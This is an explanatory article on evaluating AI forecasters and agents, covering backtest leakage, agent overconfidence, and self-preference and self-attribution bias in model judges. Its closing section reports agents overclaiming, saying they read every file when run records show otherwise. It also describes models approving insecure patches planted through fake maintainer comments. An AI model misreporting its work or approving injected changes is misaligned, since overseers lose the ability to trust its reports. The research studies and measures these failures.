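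Metaculus has more recent evidence from people and bots answering the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means a tie. The p-value was 0.935, so the result is almost no evidence that either team is better. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The bots have clearly closed most of that gap, but their improvement from −1.25 in spring 2026 to −0.26 in summer could easily be luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

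A published score can also change when the forecasts haven't. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their lead over the market was the same. Dominus traced the fall to the index's reference value, the market's average Brier score, which rose by 37% as new questions settled. Comparing a model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore have been misleading. The choice of scale also affects forecasts of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that switching from the Brier score to the Brier Index moved its projected date for parity from March to May 2027, because a straight-line trend on one scale is curved on the other.

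A ranking also depends on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 about events with a 50% chance. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but has no special knowledge of the others, for an overall Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an overall score of about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, but a company worried about rare disasters should hire the first. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates.

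### How answers leak into a backtest

A live test lasts until its questions settle, which often takes months. In a backtest, the tester uses questions that have already settled and tries to hide the answers from the forecaster. This gives a score within hours, but the score is trustworthy only if no information about the outcomes leaked to the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues found leaks through the questions, the search results and the model's training.

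When a backtest includes only questions that have already settled, a model can sometimes deduce the answer from that fact alone. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because a yes could not have settled before 2026. Similarly, a question set by Halawi and colleagues included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The set contained only questions that had settled by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set could be answered this way, as could at least 10% in another set by Tao and colleagues. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer would be known by the time of the backtest.

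Questions that a program writes from later news are even easier to guess, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Weak classifiers looking for shortcuts correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues had produced this way. Such questions can also be oddly specific. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

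Search engines leak later information because their date filters are unreliable. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024, they found a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even when every page has the right date, a modern search engine's ranking can reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Fixing this requires an older or much simpler search engine, which also finds less.

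Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data. This date doesn't guarantee that the model lacks information about later events, although testers often assume it does. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody later adds news to its instructions.

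### Detecting and measuring leakage

The most common check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. If the model did much better on earlier questions, testers suspect that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still failed, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier score. A model knows more about the months just before and after its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that testers cannot separate this effect from memory using only the backtest's forecasts and outcomes, however many they have.

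An outside comparison can show whether leaked answers improved a model's score. One method is to check for a sudden jump in error exactly at the model's training cutoff, because memorised answers stop there, while general knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a second one that could not have seen any of the answers. In an invented example, the tested model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.19 on later ones, while the second model scores 0.18 and 0.21 on the same questions. The tested model got worse by 0.04 and the second by 0.03. The extra 0.01 is the estimated benefit from leakage, so the tested model's adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.16.

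The clean model has to use recent information in much the same way as the tested model. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared one of Alibaba's Qwen models with GPT-5. When they compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model that makes little use of recent knowledge, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

The methods were tested on deliberately planted leakage. Two copies of one model were trained on the same 95 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text, except that invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Reading a question's outcome once improved the first copy's Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and reading it 64 times improved the score by 0.063. There was no detectable gain on questions whose outcomes it had not read. The jump at the cutoff appeared clearly in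 this copy, but at 0.052 it was about twice the true average gain of 0.024, partly because the planted stories had also made the model more inclined to answer "no" to later questions. A jump is therefore good evidence of leakage but a poor estimate of how much to subtract from a score.

Even a vague memory can help a lot. If leaked information pulls a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value towards the outcome, the squared error falls by

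honest squared error × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model's forecast without leakage would be 60% for an event that happened, a squared error of 0.16. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. The formula also implies that leakage helps most where the forecast without it would be furthest off. In the experiment, the gain from 64 readings was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

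Among current models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a signature of leakage. A comparison of its backtest forecasts with live forecasts from two related models showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.124. However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that was not significant. Five models that had looked suspicious on the simple check showed no significant leakage, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10. A leakage effect of 0.03, which is larger than most of the gaps between leading forecasters, could easily have gone unnoticed.

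Another approach is to test directly what the model has memorized. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, or whether the answer was "unknown". The prompt contained no news, so a confident answer had to come from training. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%.

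In the next test, the model's forecasts from news headlines were more accurate where this recall was stronger. For each one-step rise in the model's rating of a headline, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average, and a one-standard-deviation increase in recall added another 0.067 points. After the model's December 2023 cutoff, recall fell almost to zero and the link between recall and accuracy was no longer significant. The fall in recall is strong evidence that the measure picks up memory. The loss of significance is weaker evidence, because when recall is near zero for every company, a regression has little variation from which to detect a link.

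*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) audits models without needing their internal probabilities. Each model receives American economic data for one month and proposes trading ideas, sometimes with the date visible and sometimes with it hidden. If its proposals from the same figures become more pessimistic when it sees "September 2008", it is using its memory of the crisis. Jia also tests the models with data misdated by five and a half years. All six models from 2026 reacted significantly to both changes, as did four of the five from 2025, but none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. Hiding answers from newer models may therefore be getting harder. Jia also found that models' recall of market movements stopped up to eight months before their developers' stated cutoffs, so a check for a jump at the stated cutoff may be testing the wrong date. A full audit of a mid-priced commercial model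 cost $19 to $30.

### Developing on the past and testing on the future

FutureSearch uses backtests to develop its forecasting agent and live tournaments to test it. Its backtest has 1,907 settled questions, each with a stored collection of web pages from before the outcome. The agent can search only those pages. A full run takes a few hours and costs about $2,000. If a developer changes the agent's instructions, the company can compare the old and new versions on the same questions and pages. A live tournament would take months to produce a few hundred answers, and nobody could rerun it with the old instructions.

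This kind of control can prevent expensive mistakes. FutureSearch ran the same models through its own agent software and through their developers' software. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 with OpenAI's software, at about four times the cost per forecast. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change with Anthropic's software at the same effort setting. A company that had tested only GPT-5.5 might have switched every model to its developer's software and paid several times as much, even though only GPT-5.5 improved.

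Stored pages prevent leaks through search but not through training. FutureSearch looked for signs that Claude Opus 5 had learned the backtest's outcomes in training and found that most of the model's wins were correct "no" answers to questions with a deadline. The company attributes these to good research, but a model whose training data covered the period and contained no such event would also answer "no". The company accepts that it can't rule out an advantage from more recent training, the same effect that made clean models fail the check in Zhang and Stadie's study.

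Developers can also overfit a backtest by keeping changes that happen to suit its questions, and FutureSearch gives this as its reason for treating live tournaments as the real test. When it published its account, its agent ranked first of 163 bots in Metaculus's Summer 2026 tournament, which was still running. The company is reporting on its own product, keeps the system's internals private and wrote the backtest, so outsiders must take much of the 0.010 lead on trust. They can check the tournament ranking, because Metaculus chose the questions and calculated the scores.

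The live test is much less precise, though. If the standard deviation is 0.065, as FutureSearch's figures imply, 300 independent live questions would give 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.0105. If the questions came in correlated groups like those in the earlier example, the difference would have to be about 0.018 for the same power. A season of live forecasting can therefore show that a backtest was badly wrong, but it could easily fail to confirm a lead of 0.010.

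## How well models judge their own work

A season of live forecasting is too slow for most decisions about an agent's work. If an agent has just written a script to move a company's orders to a new database, the company wants to know tonight whether the script is correct. The easiest check is to ask a model. Its answer can be wrong in at least three ways, and experimenters detect each with a different comparison.

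| Effect | What experimenters compare |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | A model's stated chance of success, and the share of attempts that succeed |
| Self-preference | A model's verdict on its own work, and its verdict on equally good work by others |
| Self-attribution bias | A model's rating of an action in a fresh session, and its rating of the same action when the conversation presents it as the model's own |

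These effects can occur separately. A reviewer that gives every script a 90% chance of working is overconfident if half of them fail, but it treats all authors alike. A reviewer that ranks its own script above an equally good one shows self-preference, even if it rates both too low. The effects also need different remedies. Moving the review to a new session can remove self-attribution bias, but it won't correct a model's overconfidence.

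### Overconfidence about coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks typically require changing about 100 lines across four files, and automated tests check whether the proposed change, or patch, works.

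A second agent, running the same model in its own session, estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. The researchers collected estimates before the work began and after the patch was finished. In a third condition, they told the agent to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

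| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

After reading the finished patches, every model predicted more than twice as many successes as it achieved. All nine sets of estimates in the table also had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always estimating 50%. The best set, Claude's estimates after a search for bugs, scored 0.26.

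The ratings of finished patches had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, so they were little better than random at separating good patches from bad ones. If they had separated them well, a company could have tolerated the overconfidence, because it could have sent the lowest-rated patches to a person.

The estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, although the estimating agent had less information. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the work (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after it (0.42 to 0.67), so the difference could be luck. If the difference is real, a finished patch may look plausible and distract the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software.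 The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37%, then to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. The estimates fell more on tasks that Claude went on to solve (46 points) than on those it didn't (38 points), so a drop was not a sign that a run was going badly. A company that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good ones at least as often as bad ones. Gemini's estimates became more informative during the run, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, while GPT's stayed close to chance throughout.

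A good AUROC doesn't prove that a model can judge its own work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a score pooled over many tasks mixes real foresight with the effects of task difficulty and the stage each run has reached. An agent that gives easy tasks an 80% chance of success and hard ones 40% will get a good AUROC without looking at its work. Comparing several attempts at the same task, at the same stage, would remove the effects of difficulty and stage.

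Agents can probably find out more in practice than this experiment suggests, because a reviewer that can run the code has better evidence than one that can only read it. Still, the experiment shows that reading alone was a poor check for these three models.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

An ordinary reviewer gets a patch and estimates the chance that it is correct. A bug-finding reviewer is told to look for problems first, such as unusual inputs the patch doesn't handle, and only then to estimate that chance. The bug-finding instructions clearly reduced the most dangerous kind of error, which is high confidence in a patch that fails. The share of failed patches that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. The cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

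A failed patch for the online catalogue OpenLibrary shows how searching for bugs can help. The patch was supposed to make a new type of book identifier appear in results by adding one line to the list of fields the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this sensible and gave 85%. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and gave 25%, because it noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the response.

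One good catch doesn't prove that the method works, though. When most patches fail, a reviewer can improve its calibration by lowering every estimate, without identifying which patches are bad. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that failed and for patches that passed.

| Model | Average fall for failed patches | Average fall for patches that passed | p-value of the difference |
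|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the bug-finding instructions lowered all estimates about equally. A curve fitted to past estimates with known results can do this better and with less computation, by turning each stated probability into a more realistic one. This reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the instructions reduced it only to 0.30. But the curve doesn't change the order of the estimates, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates must be fairly close to 35%, so they are well calibrated but not very helpful for choosing between patches.

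The estimates from Gemini and Claude fell further on patches that failed than on those that succeeded, which suggests that the search gave these models some useful information. However, neither difference is statistically significant, and Gemini's figure for successful patches rests on very few cases because it solved only 22 of the 100 tasks. A company with a record of past results should first use it to correct the estimates. It may still want the bug search for its list of suspected faults, since a programmer can check each one, such as a claim that a function drops a field.

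### Judging an action in the same conversation

The reviewers in that experiment worked in fresh sessions, but many coding tools ask the session that wrote the code whether the code is right. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having ten models rate code and other actions in three formats. In the baseline format, the user's message in a new session contained the action and asked for a rating. In another format, the action appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

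In one coding test, a model's ratings of patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh session, 0.92 when the patch was the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Given one patch that passes its tests and one that fails, the model would rank them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in a fresh session and 11 times in 100 when it rated the patch in the response that contained it. Most of the change came from ratings for faulty patches, which rose more than ratings for correct patches.

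These figures come from one setting. Khullar and colleagues name GPT-5 as the model rating its own code in one passage and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging a patch by reading it. The fresh reviewers on SWE-bench Pro scored only 0.51 to 0.58, though with different models and tasks, so the fall may not be the same size on harder work.

The same bias appeared in other settings. In one, the researchers hid comments in a codebase that posed as notes from its maintainer and asked for insecure code, then kept the patches in which a model had obeyed. In one version of this test, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh session, but 0 when it appeared to have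 sent the document itself. The opposite change, from a low rating to a high one, was a fifth to a tenth as common. Giving a model more room to reason before rating didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Developers can easily miss this effect. To test a reviewer, a developer usually collects a fixed set of good and bad patches, often from other models or from people, and checks whether the reviewer tells them apart. Khullar and colleagues found that when the patches came from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented them as the reviewer's own. It fell only when the model judged patches it had actually written. A developer who relies on the fixed set will therefore see a nearly perfect reviewer, set the approval threshold accordingly, and then use the reviewer on its own patches, which the test didn't include. Testing the reviewer on patches it has just written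 avoids this problem.

In these experiments, the bias was also easy to avoid by copying the action into a new session before asking for a rating. Developers may still prefer to ask in the same session because it is simpler to program and cheaper, since the model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. The experiments used short exchanges, so they don't measure how strong the bias is after an agent has worked for hours.

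A session that gives a supplier a 90% chance of delivering and then decides whether the supplier delivered is in a similar position, although nobody in this experiment settled forecasts. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites research which found that models become more confident in an answer when they see that they gave it earlier, but also give contrary advice more weight than probability theory justifies. A session can therefore be too confident in its answer and still abandon it too readily when a user objects.

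### Telling a model who wrote the work

Anyone who has a model review work in a new session must still decide whether to tell it who wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues tested this with insecure patches by telling models in fresh sessions that they had written the patch themselves, that another model had, or nothing about the author. This information had far less effect than the structure of the conversation, and a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

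*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model chose 20 for a single story and repeated the task 30 times. The judges never saw any text written by a model, so they couldn't recognise an author by style. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by others that it had rated about equally without labels. They then asked the judge to rate the selections again, this time labelling each one as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely.

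On a scale from 1 to 7, judges scored selections labeled as their own 0.43 points higher on average than selections labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true. The real author made almost no difference. All ten judges showed a gap in this direction, but it arose in different ways. Six raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labeled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another's.

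The two results are closer than they look. A gap of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point one. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, about 2% of the range. Their thousands of closely matched comparisons were enough to detect effects that Khullar's team could reasonably treat as negligible. The tasks also differ, since a label can more easily influence a judgement of originality than a judgement of whether code is insecure.

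Labels therefore seem to matter a little, particularly when quality is a question of taste. They can also lower ratings, as the "own" label did for the proposals' feasibility. Neither experiment undermines the other's main result, because Chae's judges never rated a selection in the session that had made it. A company can avoid both effects by having work judged in a new session without naming the author.

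### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may overrate its own patch because it can't detect the fault, or because it can but doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by testing models on the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message clearly has the knowledge to find it.

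Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

so a model that corrects both equally often has a blind spot of zero. The average across 14 open-source models was 64.5%. These were ordinary chat models, not reasoning models, which produce long working before they answer. In a further version, Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The table shows how often the models reached the correct answer.

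| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Mathematical word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Solutions with errors from real model use | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, although it contains no information about the error. "But" and "However" worked slightly less well. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example in the datasets used to train ordinary chat models contains none of these words, because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. Examples generated by reasoning models contain many of them, and training a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

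Newer models do better, mainly because many of them are reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4 still had a blind spot of 41.4%, but reasoning models had a small one or did slightly better on errors in their own replies. DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached the right answer 57% of the time when its reply contained an error. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90%, close to the 91% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

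Tsui planted the errors, so the headline figure of 64.5% doesn't measure the share of mistakes that models miss in normal use. When three small models were shown their own real errors as if someone else had made them, they corrected between 4% and 11%, depending on the model and the test. They therefore knew enough to catch at least that share. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, and neither a new session nor a well-chosen word can supply that knowledge.

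Every reply in the main test also contained an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recounts earlier findings that self-correction sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones, which is one reason it proposes reviewing work in a separate session.

Noticing an error and fixing it are partly separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model recognised only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 recognised 82%, yet both corrected their own errors more often than a stronger DeepSeek model did. One proposed explanation is that the errors a strong model still makes are the difficult ones. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four small models and concluded that they mainly fail to notice errors while writing. Inserted expressions of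 uncertainty steered the models away from wrong paths, but even when the error was pointed out to them, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the working of several R1 models on mathematical word problems. The models left the error in the working but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly went back and recovered from 43% of the errors on the same problems and 82% on a harder set. Anyone who judges R1's answers by its written working would reject many correct ones.

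### Self-preference and the weak-judge objection

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares outputs. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. The coding experiment included a small test of self-preference with 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but GPT also solved more tasks, so the difference may reflect better patches. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Each model was overconfident about its own patches and the other's, so self-preference can't explain the large gaps between estimates and results.

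To test whether a model favors its own answers even when they are worse, researchers use questions with known answers. They select cases in which the judging model answered wrongly and another model answered correctly, then measure how often the judge still chooses its own answer, which it often does. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B assigned an average probability of 62% to its own wrong answer being the better one.

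Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that this selection picks out the questions that are hard for the judge. A judge that couldn't answer a question will often fail to recognise the right answer too, no matter which model wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the test. Qwen2.5-72B gave these substitutes about 43%, 19 points less than it gave its own wrong answers, and only that difference can be a preference for its own work.

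This control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some individual reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own, but the average would still be about 85% if those were counted as 100%. Most of what earlier studies measured as self-preference was therefore poor judgement of hard questions.

The remaining bias varies by task and model. On mathematics problems, only two of 11 judges still showed a statistically significant preference for their own wrong answers. On MMLU, seven did, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B kept a gap of 23 points. Larger models tended to retain more of the bias. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than equally inferior ones by others. The control may slightly understate the bias, because some of the substitute answers come from models related to the judge, and *Who Judges Matters*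 (2026) cites evidence that judges favour those as well.

The judges in that study were mostly older models, but the story experiment tested newer ones in a similar way. Before adding any labels, Chae and colleagues had each judge rate all 300 selections. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every criterion. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

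Strong biases in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as judges of paired answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if the judge chose the same answer both times. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

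| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer by another model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had no clear bias. The average bias across all 20 is less than two points, which agrees with Chae's result, but a company uses one particular judge. If that judge were LongCat, a comparison of LongCat's answers with a rival's would be badly skewed.

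It is harder to know why a judge prefers its own answers in this test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the equal scores, and their preferences may differ from the judge's. A model that prefers short answers will probably write them and also choose them when judging. Its preference for its own answers would then be consistent and, by its own standard, correct. The cause makes little difference to a company that wants a fair comparison.

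Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. That is a worthwhile gain for a change of instructions, but the same reduction would still leave LongCat with a bias of about 21 points.

### When a model's judgement carries information

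The near-perfect AUROC in one coding test shows that a model can sometimes judge its own patches very well from a fresh session. There is also evidence that models contain information about their own errors that doesn't reach their stated estimates. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* describes research in which a model represented the correct answer internally but consistently gave a wrong one. In other research, models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour. This suggests that a model has some access to information about itself that an outsider lacks, but the advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

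*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a way to predict a coding agent's success without relying on the model's stated confidence. The method records the model's internal values at each action, averages them over the run and trains a simple classifier on the averages, using runs that automated tests have already marked. It requires access to the internal values, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

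Another way is to make the model consider how it could be wrong before it commits to a number. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* compares the company's forecasting agent with agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,367 questions. A Gemini agent read the reasoning behind each forecast and ranked ten habits of good forecasters by how prominent they were in it. The habits come from CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist Good Judgment used to train human forecasters for a tournament, as *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) explains.

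FutureSearch's agent made the most accurate forecasts, and listing ways the forecast could be wrong was among the three most prominent habits in 37.8% of them. The figure was 9.5% for Claude, 6.8% for GPT and 4.3% for Gemini. For example, when asked whether the US Congress would pass a temporary funding law that lasted beyond 21 November, FutureSearch's agent first listed three ways this could fail to happen, beginning with a government shutdown that continued to the end of the year. It then put the chance at 84%, and Congress did pass the law.

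FutureSearch acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Its agent may be more accurate for other reasons, and its forecasts have standing sections for the strongest arguments on each side, so the habit may partly reflect a template. In the coding experiment, GPT's search for bugs lowered its estimates without helping it tell good patches from bad ones. Listing objections could likewise make a forecaster less confident about everything, which would help only if it had been overconfident. Running the same agent on the same questions with and without the list would show whether the objections improve its discrimination or just lower its confidence.

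## What self-written reports leave out or get wrong

An agent's verdict on a patch is a single number that automated tests can later confirm or refute, while a written report contains many separate claims. Suppose the agent's forecast about the supplier's release was wrong, and its postmortem includes these three sentences.

| Sentence in the postmortem | What it describes | Typical fault | What can check it |
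|---|---|---|---|
| "I read all 40 pages of release notes." | An action | The agent did less than it reports | The run record |
| "I repaired the search tool, and it now works." | A result | The agent never tested the tool, or the test failed | The test's output, or a new test |
| "The forecast failed because my information was out of date." | A cause | The explanation is plausible but wrong | Evidence against other causes, such as a new forecast made with current information |

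Any of these sentences can be false while the others are true, so confirming that the agent read all 40 pages does not explain why the forecast failed.

### Reading some files and reporting all of them

Overclaiming means reporting work that the run's record shows the agent did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured it with a test called OverclaimBench. Twelve models reviewed collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a billing service, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection. Each model had to write a one-page brief and describe the scope of its review.

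Code measured how much each agent read by searching the output of its tool calls for lines that appear in only one file of the collection. A file counted as touched if the output contained at least one such line from it. Seeing the file's name in a folder listing did not count. Reading by subagents that the main agent started was included. When an agent had left files untouched, a Claude model compared the list of those files with the final report and decided whether the report disclosed the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review.

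OverclaimBench only compares a claim with a record, so it needs no evidence about intent. Proving a lie would require showing that the model knew its statement was false, which is very hard to establish for a language model. If an agent reports reading 240 files but read only one according to the record, the claim is false whether the model was trying to deceive, lost track of its work or wrote what reviews usually contain. An agent that reads half the files and reports reading them all also overclaims, even if it finds every defect.

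| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 77% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews misled the user. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them "in full", and it missed all three planted errors. In a better report, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

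A report can also mislead without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the agent had touched only 136 of the modules. Models mislead in different ways. In its incomplete reviews, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed complete coverage 8 times and omitted the gap 54 times, while Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims and no omissions. Counting only false statements would make Grok look much more honest, but 76% of its incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 59% of Opus's.

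Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from unread text, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and fewer than 2% of the others. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them were in the proof scenario, where the defects were hard to spot. But readers of these reviews knew that the search was incomplete and could look further.

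The 67.9% figure understates how often agents read incompletely, because a file counted as read if the agent read even one line. Among the runs that opened every file, 18% covered less than half of the lines. An agent can also read a flawed passage without checking it. A model given a single flawed proof sometimes restated the flawed step in its correct form, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. The run record can't show that this claim is false, because the agent did open the file.

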